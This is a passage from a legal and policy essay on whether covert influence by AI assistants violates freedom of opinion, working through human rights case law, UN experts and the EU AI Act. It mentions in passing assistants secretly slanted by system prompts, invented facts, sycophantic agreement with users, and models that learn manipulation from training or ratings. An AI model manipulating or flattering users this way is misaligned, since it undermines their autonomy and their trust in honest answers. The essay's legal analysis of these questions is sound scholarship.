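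Kokkinakis v. Greece gives limited support to a right against manipulation, though people who want such a right sometimes rely on it. The Court protected Kokkinakis's freedom to persuade, and Kyriakaki's beliefs mattered only as a reason Greece could give for restricting him. The judgment therefore allows a state to punish improper pressure on someone's beliefs, but the Court did not decide that a state must do so, or that such pressure violates the target's own rights.

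A second Greek case, decided in 1998, shows how much the relationship between two people can matter. Greek courts had convicted air force officers of proselytising junior airmen and civilians. The European Court accepted the convictions that concerned the airmen, who could not easily walk away from a superior, but found no evidence of improper pressure on the civilians.

### Three protections and the support for each

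Lawyers commonly divide freedom of thought and opinion into three protections: people may keep their opinions private, and nobody may manipulate those opinions or punish people for them. Aswad traces the list to a 2006 commentary on the European Convention by the Dutch lawyer Ben Vermeulen. Vermeulen relied mainly on a short footnote about interrogation methods that deprive suspects of control over their minds, and on a 1996 decision that mentioned religious indoctrination by the state. Later writers repeated the list, sometimes citing one another. Aswad thought this too weak a basis for interpreting a different treaty and examined the Covenant separately, but arrived at much the same three protections.

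The ban on punishing people for their opinions has the strongest support. It follows naturally from the words "without interference", and the Committee states it explicitly in its 2011 comment. The Committee has also found violations in several cases in which governments persecuted their opponents, including in Zaire and Equatorial Guinea. The protection extends to opinions that the authorities wrongly believe someone holds.

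Privacy has good support in the drafting history, since forced disclosure was the abuse that worried Chafee. The UN Human Rights Committee also recognises a freedom not to express an opinion, but cites no decided case in support. It is less certain that the right covers companies that infer people's opinions without asking. Aswad argues that it may, because search histories and reading habits reveal what people think and many users do not understand how much companies collect. However, nobody forces these users to state a view, so their situation differs from that of a witness before a congressional committee.

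Protection against manipulation depends most on scholarship. The wording could cover it, and the British remarks of 1950 support that reading. But the Committee's decision on Kang concerned coercion, and the other decisions Aswad lists concern persecution. None of these decisions holds that manipulation alone violated freedom of opinion.

### Where scholars and UN experts draw the line

Manfred Nowak's 1993 commentary on the Covenant is the usual starting point. Nowak holds that Article 19(1) protects the right to form an opinion and develop it by reasoning, and that states must not interfere through indoctrination, brainwashing, psychoactive drugs or "other means of manipulation". He admits that it is hard to say where interference begins, but would draw the line at influencing people against their will or without their consent, using "coercion, threat or similar, unauthorized means".

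Advertising and advocacy could loosely count as interference with the right to hold opinions, but nobody could reasonably call them human rights violations. Aswad therefore proposes that an influence violates the right if it is deliberate, lacks the person's consent, and either overwhelms their will or manipulates their reasoning. The last condition relies on the idea of manipulation, so it brings philosophical disagreements about that idea into the law.

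David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert who advises governments, discussed the right in a 2018 report on AI. Aswad quotes his examples of inappropriate coercion, all of them extreme: forced neurological interventions, indoctrination programmes such as re-education camps, and threats of violence. But Kaye also wrote that AI must not "invisibly supplant, manipulate or interfere with" people's ability to form and hold opinions, which is a much wider standard. He acknowledged that the lack of decided cases left "more questions than answers".

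The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre argues for reviving freedom of thought, which she treats as closely connected to freedom of opinion. *Freedom of Thought* (2024), a report she wrote with Aaron Shull for the Canadian think tank CIGI, compares violations of freedom of thought to torture and slavery, which nothing can justify. Alegre and Shull also accept that many influences on people's thinking are lawful, and that free thought depends on being able to hear other people's ideas. They want the Human Rights Committee to write a new general comment explaining how to tell lawful influence from unlawful manipulation.

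They also describe freedom of thought as part of *jus cogens*, the small group of rules that bind every state and that no treaty can override. This claim is open to doubt. The UN's International Law Commission published a list of examples in 2022 that included the bans on torture and slavery but not freedom of thought, though it did not present the list as complete.

Other UN experts have taken up the subject since Kaye's report. According to CIGI, a 2021 report by Ahmed Shaheed, then Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, was the first by any Special Rapporteur to focus on freedom of thought in the modern world. Shaheed added a fourth element to the usual three, an environment that enables people to think freely. Governments can work towards such an environment, but this element is hard to treat as absolute because no government can fully provide it. Irene Khan, who succeeded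 Kaye, has also paid increasing attention to freedom of opinion online.

National courts have also begun to use the right. In 2019, Spain's Constitutional Court treated "ideological freedom", the Spanish constitution's term for freedom of thought, as relevant to a case about political parties using personal data to profile and target voters.

With conversational AI in mind, Rinaldi argues that Article 9 of the European Convention should be read to protect the process by which people form beliefs and political judgements, as well as the beliefs themselves. Rinaldi also argues that freedom of opinion under Article 10 should protect the stage between private thought and public expression. The proposal would give undecided voters some protection, but a court would have to extend Article 9 well beyond its present use. Protection under Article 10 would also be weaker than under Article 9, since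 states may restrict the freedoms in Article 10.

### The danger of stretching an absolute right

For most rights, a court asks whether someone interfered with the right and then whether the interference was justified. For instance, it may accept that a ban on a leaflet interferes with freedom of expression and still uphold the ban. With an absolute right, the court can ask only the first question, so the outcome depends on how it defines interference.

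If a slanted headline counted as interference with freedom of opinion, no public interest could excuse it. Courts would then have to condemn much ordinary journalism or start weighing interests, which would make the right less than absolute. The Committee's language about necessity in Kang's case shows how easily such weighing can begin. The European Court deals with a similar difficulty in the absolute ban on inhuman treatment by requiring a minimum level of severity. Freedom of opinion could have a similar threshold, but lawyers would first need to agree on what makes an influence severe. They might consider how much control the influencer has, whether the target can discover the influence, and how easily the target can escape it.

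A very broad reading of Article 19(1) would also conflict with Article 19(2). The UN Human Rights Committee lists political discourse, canvassing, teaching and religious discourse among the kinds of expression that Article 19(2) protects. All of them can involve trying to change people's minds, so persuasion alone cannot violate Article 19(1).

Some judges in the Kokkinakis case worried more about who would decide which influences were improper. Judge Pettiti, who voted with the majority, warned that the Greek law let the state judge how weak-minded a person was in order to punish whoever had talked to them, and that an authoritarian government could abuse this power. Pettiti still accepted limits on coercion and "manipulative techniques".

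Judge Martens went further and argued that the state should normally stay out of it altogether. He thought that respecting human freedom means accepting that adults can decide their own fate, and that it is very hard to say where insistent teaching turns into something like brainwashing. He noted that a 1984 Dutch study of new religious movements had found no evidence in the Netherlands of the extreme methods that people accused them of using. He thought ordinary criminal law could deal with any use of force.

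Three other judges thought the Court had protected the persuader too much. Judges Foighel and Loizou wrote that people who use means intended to "entrap someone and dominate his mind" do not respect the freedom of others. Judge Valticos called Kyriakaki the "ideal victim". He seems to have inferred this mostly from her being a "naïve woman" married to a cantor. His reasoning gives some support to Pettiti's warning about letting officials assess other people's minds.

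The fear of abuse also has a basis in the drafting history. In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed denying freedom of expression to anyone who used it to advocate fascism or aggression or to spread false news. The British delegate said that most delegations believed any such limit, however noble its purpose, would clear the way for a totalitarian regime.

These objections are strongest when the target can see what is happening. Kyriakaki knew that two strangers were talking to her about religion, and she could have asked them to leave. Martens's trust in adults to look after themselves is less convincing if they don't know anyone is trying to influence them. But the danger of abuse remains even when influence is hidden, because a government could accuse its critics of secretly manipulating the public.

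A state can act against manipulative speech without broadening its reading of Article 19(1), because Article 19(3) lets it restrict expression to protect the rights of others. The Committee gives the example of protecting voters from intimidation or coercion, and insists that such measures must not impede political debate. This gives people less protection than an absolute guarantee, but it requires the government to show that its own interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

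## Does an assistant's influence interfere with freedom of opinion?

No court or UN body seems to have decided whether a conversational assistant can violate someone's freedom of opinion. The argument that it can, and that states must respond, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Freedom of opinion covers how people form opinions, not only the opinions they already hold.
2. Manipulation can interfere with that freedom even without coercion.
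3. The right also concerns what private companies do, because states must protect people from them and because companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights.
4. Assistants manipulate users' opinions.
5. States must therefore act against it.

The first premise is the most secure. There is good evidence that companies could do what the fourth describes, but much less that they do it now.

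### Forming an opinion

Article 19(1) protects a right to "hold" opinions, and this right would be easy to evade if it were read literally to cover only opinions people have already formed. Someone still making up their mind about a congestion charge would have no opinion for anyone to interfere with. A government could control every school and newspaper until people had formed the opinions it wanted, and then comply with the article by leaving those opinions alone.

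The record also supports a broader reading. Aswad notes that in 1948 the chair of the UN Commission on Human Rights described freedom of opinion as the "right to form any opinion". Kaye, the former Special Rapporteur, later agreed with Nowak that the right includes developing an opinion by reasoning. This matters for assistants because, as Cheong points out, people use chatbots to brainstorm, write and talk through their doubts, so a chatbot can influence an idea before the user has finished forming it.

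One objection is that a different article covers the process of thinking. Shaheed's 2021 report to the UN General Assembly quotes a commentator who calls thought a process and opinion "the result of this process". On that view, Article 18 protects people while they are thinking, and Article 19(1) protects them only once they have formed an opinion. Aswad replies that Kaye's position undermines this division. The dispute has little practical effect under the Covenant, because Article 18 protects thought just as absolutely and the same argument could be made under that article.

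The autocomplete experiments make it hard to believe an older objection, that nobody can interfere with what another person privately thinks. Argentina's delegate, whom Aswad cites, said in 1948 that freedom of opinion would survive even a "stranglehold" from outside. That may be true of a prisoner who silently disagrees with the guards, but the opinions of the participants in the experiments moved towards the AI's suggestions, while most of them denied that it had influenced them.

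### Manipulation without coercion

Someone who gives in to a threat usually knows what they think and keeps quiet about it, whereas successful manipulation changes what they think. Manipulation therefore looks at least as serious as coercion for a right that protects opinions and not just behaviour. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum make the related argument that manipulation undermines people's autonomy by subverting their power to make decisions.

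Shaheed describes three ways of altering someone's thoughts that could violate freedom of thought: coercion, direct interference with the brain (for example, with drugs), and manipulation, which works through a person's ordinary psychological processes.

The clearest official support for treating manipulation as interference concerns children. Shaheed reports that in 2021 the Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the UN treaty on children's rights, urged states to prohibit digital practices that "manipulate or interfere with" children's freedom of thought, and mentioned automated systems. For adults, the closest support is the Human Rights Committee's 1996 comment on the right to vote, which says that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". But states may place reasonable restrictions on the right to vote, so the comment doesn't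 show that an absolute right protects people from manipulation.

Not every influence on opinion interferes with freedom of opinion. This answers the usual objection that, if manipulation violates an absolute right, states would apparently have to prohibit far too much, including sermons about hell and idealized car advertisements. According to Shaheed, the drafters of the Covenant said that its ban on religious coercion did not cover "moral or intellectual persuasion". *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, likewise says that freedom of thought does not guarantee "immunity" from other people's thoughts or from everyday persuasion.

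Anyone who gives this answer has to accept that the law allows some manipulation and that only something worse counts as interference, because some sermons and advertisements are manipulative under several of the philosophers' definitions.

Adults are also entitled to hear one-sided arguments, and may have good reasons to want them. A resident preparing for a debate may want only the case for the congestion charge. This is a good objection to requiring assistants always to present both sides, but it does not excuse hiding that an answer is one-sided. People who know about a bias can at least try to discount the argument or ask for the other side, although warnings helped in one experiment and made no difference in another.

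Companies could also reply that users, like the resident, choose to ask the assistant a question, whereas Kyriakaki did not invite Kokkinakis to her door. But someone who asks for a neutral summary has not agreed to a secretly slanted one, just as a patient who asks a doctor for advice has not agreed to let a drug company write the answer.

An assistant's influence will usually be less serious than pressure from a state, because a dissatisfied user can try a rival assistant, whereas Kang could not leave his cell to hear a different view. Pupils and employees have less choice if their school or employer provides only one assistant.

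### Companies and the duty to protect

The Covenant binds states, but private companies make most assistants. One link between the two is the state's duty to protect people from interference by private parties. In an article published by Doughty Street Chambers, Alegre argues that states must respect freedom of thought and protect everyone in their jurisdiction from interference with it. The Human Rights Committee says much the same about freedom of opinion, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties.

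The second link is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, endorsed in 2011. Aswad explains that, under these principles, companies should avoid infringing human rights, including those in the Covenant, and address any harm to those rights in which they are involved. So if an employee secretly slants an assistant, the company should address the effects even if it never approved the change. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue a company simply for breaking them. But they carry some political weight, since the US government has called them a "floor" and not a "ceiling" for companies.

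One can reasonably object that human rights mainly restrain governments, because governments have police and prisons. If freedom of opinion applied fully between private parties, people might sue relatives over family arguments. The best reason to treat an assistant differently is the company's power. Freedex's *Mapping AI's Impact on Freedom of Expression* (2018) summarises Kaye's 2018 report, which warned that opaque AI systems may interfere with how people form opinions, whether a state or a private party runs them. CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* (2026) says that Khan's June 2026 report raises concerns about how few platforms and AI companies control information.

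In 1950, the British delegate worried that governments could control opinions by restricting people's sources of information. A company that answers questions for a billion people has some of the same power, although, unlike a totalitarian government, it has competitors. The third premise is therefore much more convincing for a widely used assistant than for a chatbot a student builds for a few friends.

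### What assistants do, and what they could do

Evidence that assistants persuade people is not enough to establish the fourth premise, because much persuasion is legitimate, and the largest effects come from open argument. The best evidence about less legitimate influence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately slanted an assistant, such as the test with one-sided answers about social media. These experiments show what a company could do.

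Grok's remarks about South Africa are the clearest case, outside of experiments, of someone secretly changing an assistant's instructions on a political subject, and users noticed the remarks at once. Few other cases are known, but this is only slightly reassuring because outsiders cannot see most system prompts and a well-hidden slant would leave few traces.

Sceptics can also point out that eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income had a tiny effect, and perhaps none. Teo would reply that whether something counts as manipulation should not depend on its effect on particular people. The law already takes this approach elsewhere. Someone who opens another person's letters interferes with their privacy even if the letters are dull, and the Human Rights Committee found a violation in Kang's case although he never converted.

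This is a good reply, but it makes the method more important. If an interference with an absolute right must be fairly serious but need not have any effect, the method has to be serious. Solitary confinement is serious enough, but an occasional slanted sentence about taxes probably isn't.

Another possible reply is that a tiny effect on each of a billion users is large in total. This is a fair point about elections but a less convincing one about freedom of opinion, because the right belongs to individuals, and slightly nudging ten thousand people does not seriously interfere with any one of them. Scale can still affect an individual indirectly. If a resident's neighbours, local reporter and councillor all rely on the same slanted assistant, fewer people are left who might correct what it told the resident.

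The remaining objection is that every answer has to be framed somehow, so no law can sensibly demand an answer without a frame. This is a reason not to call every slant an interference. It doesn't rule out calling slant an interference when it is deliberate and concealed, because a court can ask whether a company chose the frame to influence users' opinions and whether it hid this from them.

### Where to set the threshold

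Shaheed suggests judging each case by four factors: consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. In *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference with the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Keese and Leiser (2024) propose a similar test. They ask whether the influence or its originator was hidden, and whether the target was vulnerable or at a disadvantage in power or information. They also consider how important the affected thoughts were, how often the influence occurred and how long it lasted.

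**Hiddenness.** Shaheed asks whether a "reasonable person" would have been aware of the intended influence. This test would cover secret system prompts and unlabelled advertisements, but not an obvious guilt trip. Keese and Leiser's version is stricter because it also covers influence whose originator is hidden. Only their version would cover an assistant that announces it will argue for a congestion charge but does not mention that the firm hoping to build the toll cameras is paying for the argument. A reasonable person would be aware of the influence, but not of who was behind it.

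**Lack of consent.** Shaheed says that consent can be explicit or tacit but must be free and informed, so a sentence on page 30 of the terms of service would probably not be enough. Used alone, this threshold would be far too broad, because nobody consents to the billboards they pass on the way to work. It would also include unintended bias, since a user who asks for a neutral summary has not agreed to a slanted one.

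Unequal power alone cannot show that an assistant interferes with freedom of opinion, because almost every teacher and newspaper has more power over what people hear than their audience does. Shaheed asks how the stronger party uses its power. Promoting one narrative to the exclusion of others counts against a company, but doing so openly and letting users change the result or appeal counts in its favour. Vulnerability can make the inequality worse. ODIHR, summarising academic proposals, lists children, the elderly, people with mental disabilities and people in custody as particularly vulnerable. The evidence on older users is too weak to justify treating everyone over 65 as particularly vulnerable when they ask about politics.

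The features of AI manipulation that Cheong lists include the ability to influence many people at once and the gradual build-up of influence over repeated conversations. Scale is a good reason for a regulator to look at the largest assistants first, but it works badly as a threshold because an assistant that gives a billion people accurate and balanced answers would meet it.

**Harm.** Some commentators require a harmful intention or effect, while others say harm only makes the interference worse. Shaheed notes that influence can impair freedom of thought even when it serves a good cause, if it undermines someone's rational decision-making. Cheong's *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values* quotes a definition by the law professor Helen Norton, which requires manipulation to be to the speaker's advantage. Norton's definition would not cover a company that secretly promoted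 the congestion charge only because it believed in clean air. Shaheed's approach would still cover that company, and it seems better suited to a right that protects people's control over their own opinions.

An assistant's slant matters more if it concerns religion rather than toothpaste, or if it lasts for months rather than appearing in one bad answer. Keese and Leiser would protect thoughts with enough "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance", which is close to the European Court's wording for the convictions that the European Convention protects. An undecided resident's hunch about a congestion charge might not qualify. But Keese and Leiser would also protect mental processes linked to the core of a person's autonomy, and deciding how to vote is presumably one of these processes.

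No single factor is a sufficient test for interference with freedom of opinion. The most workable threshold seems to be deliberate, concealed influence on a matter of some importance. Unequal power, vulnerability and long duration would make it more serious. This threshold would exclude most advertisements and sermons, because people can tell what they are. It would also miss some real harm, especially when nobody intended to influence anyone.

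### The five cases

The table shows which of the five versions of the resident's conversation about the congestion charge would meet each threshold, assuming that many people use the assistant. The sources of the thresholds do not discuss these cases.

| Case | Hiddenness | Lack of consent | Abuse of unequal power | Scale | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open argument, true facts | No | No | No | Yes | Not interference |
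| 2. Open argument, invented facts | Yes, if someone intended the invention | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Depends on the threshold |
| 3. Accurate summary, unintended lean | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not interference |
| 4. Secret instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interference, if serious enough |
| 5. Agreement with the user | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes | Depends on the user and the duration |

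An assistant that argues openly with true facts clearly does not interfere with freedom of opinion. This would count as interference only under a test based on the scale of influence, and a rule against such argument would violate freedom of expression. On Klenk's account, the assistant could still be manipulative if its developer cared only about changing minds, but that is a criticism of the developer's attitude, and the resident has lost nothing that freedom of opinion protects.

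The secret instruction is the strongest case for interference, because every threshold supports that finding. The doubt is whether the influence is serious enough. One slanted answer is probably too little, but months of slanted answers to a resident who relies on the assistant for local news would be much harder to dismiss. The case would be stronger still if the city government ordered the instruction to win support for its own charge, because the Covenant binds governments directly and nobody would have to show that the right extends to private companies.

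It is hard to decide whether an assistant's invented facts interfere with freedom of opinion. If the company ordered them, almost everyone would call it manipulation. Yet politicians have long put false claims in leaflets, and nobody treats each leaflet as a violation of an absolute right. The resident also knows that the assistant is taking sides and has some reason to check what it says. A state can often deal with such lies under ordinary fraud or election laws. If the model produced the falsehood by itself, the company may have been careless, but it was not trying to interfere with anyone's opinion.

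The unintended lean does not count as interference under a test that requires deliberate influence, such as Aswad's, but it does under one that considers only the effect on the user, such as Cheong's. Requiring deliberate influence seems better for an absolute right, because otherwise a developer could violate the right without knowing it or being able to avoid it. If the developer finds the lean and keeps it on purpose, it would count under Aswad's test too, because it would then be deliberate as well as concealed.

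An assistant's tendency to agree with users is hard to classify because it does not promote any single view. A user can see that the assistant agrees, but may not realise that it would have agreed with the opposite view too. This hardly seems to violate a human right in one conversation about traffic. It might if an assistant agrees with an isolated user, day after day, that colleagues are plotting against them, especially if the developer knew about such conversations and did nothing.

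### When the government decides what is neutral

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not specify what states must do. States are usually required only to make reasonable efforts to protect people from each other. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court held that even the duty to protect life must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. A state would therefore not violate freedom of opinion each time a company slanted an answer, but it might if it knew about a serious, continuing practice and ignored it.

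The most obvious remedy, a law requiring assistants to be politically neutral, could be worse than the problem. Suppose parliament lets a ministry decide what is neutral, and that ministry supports a congestion charge. It could then tell companies to call the charge a "clean air contribution" and to leave out a study that found the charge had little effect on traffic, on the grounds that the study is misleading.

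By the thresholds above, this is a more serious interference than a company's secret instruction. Users have not consented to it, and if the ministry gives its guidance privately, they will not know about it. The ministry can fine companies or shut them down. Its rule also covers every assistant in the country, so a user who suspects a slant cannot escape it by switching assistants.

Cheong cites media reports that ERNIE, an assistant made by the Chinese company Baidu, avoided criticising Chinese policies but readily criticised other countries. Democracies can apply pressure more subtly. The US executive order of July 2025 on "woke" AI concerned government purchases, and a government is entitled to choose the tools its own staff use. But if a developer changes its public assistant to win those contracts, the answers everyone else receives change too, even though no law required it.

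Some of the people Shaheed consulted similarly warned that governments could use the proposed duty to create an enabling environment for free thought as a justification for mass propaganda and re-education campaigns. Rinaldi argues that freedom of thought and opinion should constrain both political manipulation by AI and state regulation of it.

State-defined neutrality also threatens the right to receive information under Article 19(2). *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines whose speech rights a government would impede if it forced AI companies to moderate more strictly or more leniently. The paper considers whether the AI itself could hold such rights and sets out an argument against this: only beings with well-being can have rights, well-being requires consciousness, and AI is not conscious. It also considers rights that do not depend on the holder's moral importance,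 such as the legal rights of corporations.

The user's claim does not depend on whether the assistant or its maker has a right to speak. A resident who can no longer learn about the traffic study from an assistant has lost access to information in either case. The government would have to show that the restriction was lawful, necessary and proportionate, the standard that Khan repeated in 2026. It could hardly do so for an accurate study that it found inconvenient.

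Leaving everything to companies is not neutral either. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* cites a study in which Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argue that AI companies' moderation policies fall short of international human rights standards. Users may not be able to choose between trusting companies and trusting governments, because the two can work together. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’* reports Khan's warning that state authority and the power of dominant technology companies are converging, and that this threatens people's ability to form independent opinions.

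The safest step a state can take is to release its own information. Shaheed discusses a case about death penalty statistics in Kyrgyzstan, in which the Human Rights Committee held that freedom of thought and expression includes access to state-held information. A city that publishes all its traffic data helps residents, journalists and assistants judge the congestion charge without telling them what to conclude.

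A state can also regulate what companies do without deciding what their assistants should say. If it bans secret instructions to favour one side, a judge can apply the ban by reading the system prompt, without forming an opinion about traffic. Some instructions would still be hard to judge. "Stress the benefits of the charge" clearly favours one side, but "follow the expert consensus" could be a sensible request for accuracy or a way of excluding one side, depending on whether there is a consensus and who decides. An independent regulator, which Khan recommends, would be less likely than a ministry to settle such questions in the government's favour.

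A ban on secret instructions would not address unintended bias in an assistant's answers. To ban that bias as well, the state would have to appoint someone to decide what each answer should have contained.

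## Laws on manipulative AI and what they leave out

Most laws that apply to manipulative AI protect people's health, money or votes. Few protect opinions themselves, so a company could secretly use its assistant to change what users think without breaking most of these laws. The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025.

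### The EU ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act prohibits an AI system only if it meets several conditions at once. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets each condition, but they do not bind the courts.

The ban covers the company that supplies a system and any organisation that uses it professionally. If a shop adds a manipulative instruction to an assistant built on another company's model, the shop may be liable. The supplier may also be liable if it could have foreseen the misuse and took no reasonable precautions. The ban also applies to systems released under free and open-source licences.

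To fall under the ban, a system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The standard subliminal example is an image that flashes by too fast to notice. The Commission also lists "misdirection", drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. A summary that dwells on the benefits of a congestion charge arguably does the same.

Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out. The Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, explains that a system may pick up manipulation from its training data. A system may also learn to manipulate because doing so earns better ratings from people. Sycophancy arises similarly,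 so flattery could in principle count as purposefully manipulative. But the Commission excludes incidental manipulation if the supplier has taken suitable precautions against likely significant harm.

A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. An assistant that invents a traffic study by accident will usually fall outside the ban if the company has warned users about such errors and added safeguards. The Commission is stricter about systems that companies offer for sensitive purposes, including elections.

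The Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that even correct information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision.

The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would respond, but they can consider one particular person if the manipulation is personalised. They don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, as long as the technique was likely to change it.

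The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The Commission mainly has physical, psychological, financial and economic harm in mind. It suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can add up over time, but Krook (2025), discussing the Act before lawmakers had finalised it, thought the Act unlikely to prevent harm from long manipulative conversations with chatbots.

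### A changed opinion without a harmful decision

Suppose a company secretly instructs its assistant to favour a congestion charge. Over several months, a resident who opposed the charge comes to support it. The resident doesn't vote, sign anything or even mention the subject to a friend.

In its guidelines, the Commission associates manipulation with covert techniques and says that a persuasive system explains its objectives and gives relevant and accurate information. By that description, the company has probably manipulated the resident. But the resident has not taken any decision, so it is hard to see what behaviour the assistant distorted. The ban therefore probably does not apply.

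If the resident votes for the charge, that vote is a decision the secret instruction may have impaired. An authority would still have to identify a significant harm, and paying a few euros to drive into town is unlikely to qualify. The ban would be much easier to apply if the assistant had persuaded the resident to stop taking heart medicine.

A regulator could reply that secretly swinging a referendum harms everyone who lives in the city. The Commission gives this argument some support, because it accepts that harm to individuals can combine with wider harm to society and notes that the Act aims to protect democracy. However, it says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in every case. It also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

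According to the guidelines, an appreciable impairment can affect how people form opinions and beliefs, but the Act still requires a decision and a harm to follow.

In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission concluded that the bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. These systems obviously harm their victims, but they do not manipulate them into doing anything harmful.

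The Act also allows some hidden influence if it benefits people. The Commission gives the example of a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which it considers lawful under Article 5 because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. That is a reasonable position for a safety law, but Shaheed's account of freedom of thought makes no exception for good causes.

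### Age, disability and social situation

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. An authority does not have to show that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired an informed decision, because the law treats these people as less able to protect themselves. It must still show a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, so even if the resident were 80, their change of opinion would probably fall outside this ban too.

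The Commission's examples about older people mostly concern money and care, such as a system that targets them with unnecessary insurance and a care robot that forces them to do things against their will. The guidelines say that older people "might" have reduced cognitive capacities or struggle with AI, and that they are vulnerable if they do. This wording fits the evidence, which does not show that age alone makes people much easier to persuade. Age can still affect the outcome of a case, because the Commission would count some harms as significant for an older person that it might consider minor for others.

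In the example closest to manipulating opinions, a chatbot detects discontent among migrants and pushes them towards extremist views, including violence against other people. The violence is presumably the significant harm that the ban requires. If the chatbot pushed the same migrants towards an ordinary political party, the ban would be much harder to apply.

The Commission does not treat loneliness as a "specific" social situation, since anyone can be lonely. Companies that exploit lonely people may still break Article 5(1)(a), but an authority must also prove a manipulative technique and an impaired decision. It seems wrong to make exploiting loneliness harder to prove than exploiting age, if loneliness is often a better guide to which users of companion chatbots need protection.

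### Enforcement of the bans

A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to think a company has broken them can complain.

The bans have applied since February 2025, but according to the European Commission, the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026. Member states were supposed to choose their enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025. Some were still doing so in May 2026, when the Commission reported that there was no practical experience with the bans. By December 2026, the authorities had had four months to bring a first case about manipulation.

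The same report considered whether to add new bans. Most member states that took part saw no need. The Commission also received 547 responses to a public consultation, and slightly more than 10% of them proposed additions. One proposal was to ban AI-generated personas for political messaging, but the Commission thought they did not meet the threshold for a ban.

The Commission also reviewed 3,791 AI incidents reported from January 2024 to May 2025. A significant number involved political disinformation, mostly deepfakes (realistic fake videos and images), and it decided to keep monitoring the problem. But the incident database relied mainly on news reports, which are a reasonable way to find deepfakes but a poor way to find slanted answers, because journalists cannot report a slant that nobody has noticed.

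### Other EU rules

Several other EU rules cover parts of the problem that the bans leave out.

| Rules | Who must comply | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers and users of AI intended to influence votes | Assess and control risks | Apply from December 2027 |
| AI Act, general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models | Assess and reduce systemic risks | In force since August 2025 |
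| Digital Services Act, strictest tier | Search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Assess and reduce systemic risks | ChatGPT has until January 2027 |
| Political advertising regulation | Sponsors, advertising firms and publishers | Label advertisements and say who paid | In force since October 2025 |

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. The law allows such systems, but companies must meet extra safety requirements. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* analyses the Commission's draft guidelines on this category, which were due to become final by the end of 2026. A chatbot that a party builds to win over voters would be high-risk, and so would a tool that recommends a party based on someone's answers to a questionnaire. Companies would not have to show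 that the system changes votes.

General-purpose assistants would not count as voting advice tools under the draft if they have sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or giving only neutral facts about an election. The European Partnership for Democracy interprets the draft to mean that an assistant without such safeguards could count as one. An assistant that recommends a mayoral candidate, as Claude did for the voter in Los Angeles, could therefore create new duties for its supplier in the EU. The organisation wants the Commission to state this rule more clearly and explain which safeguards are enough.

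An assistant that secretly favours one side could still escape these rules. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the supplier says in its instructions and marketing, and a company is unlikely to advertise this kind of bias. The draft guidelines take a system's "underlying objectives" into account, which may close this gap. The rules also cover only elections and referendums, so a company that slanted answers about immigration for years, without aiming at any particular vote, might never come under them.

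The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to protecting opinions. Developers of the most capable models can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, on a large scale or among important decision-makers. Developers who sign the code agree to test their models for such risks and to reduce those risks before release.

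Because the code mentions beliefs, a change of belief can count as manipulation even if it leads to no harmful decision. However, the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that does not sign must find another way to meet the Act's requirements. The code also covers what a model could do to whole populations, so it offers little help to one resident with a slanted assistant, especially if another company added the slant through its own system prompt.

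**The Digital Services Act** regulates online platforms and search engines, and places its strictest duties on the largest. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be given that status, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says that OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. These include assessing and reducing the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections and fundamental rights.

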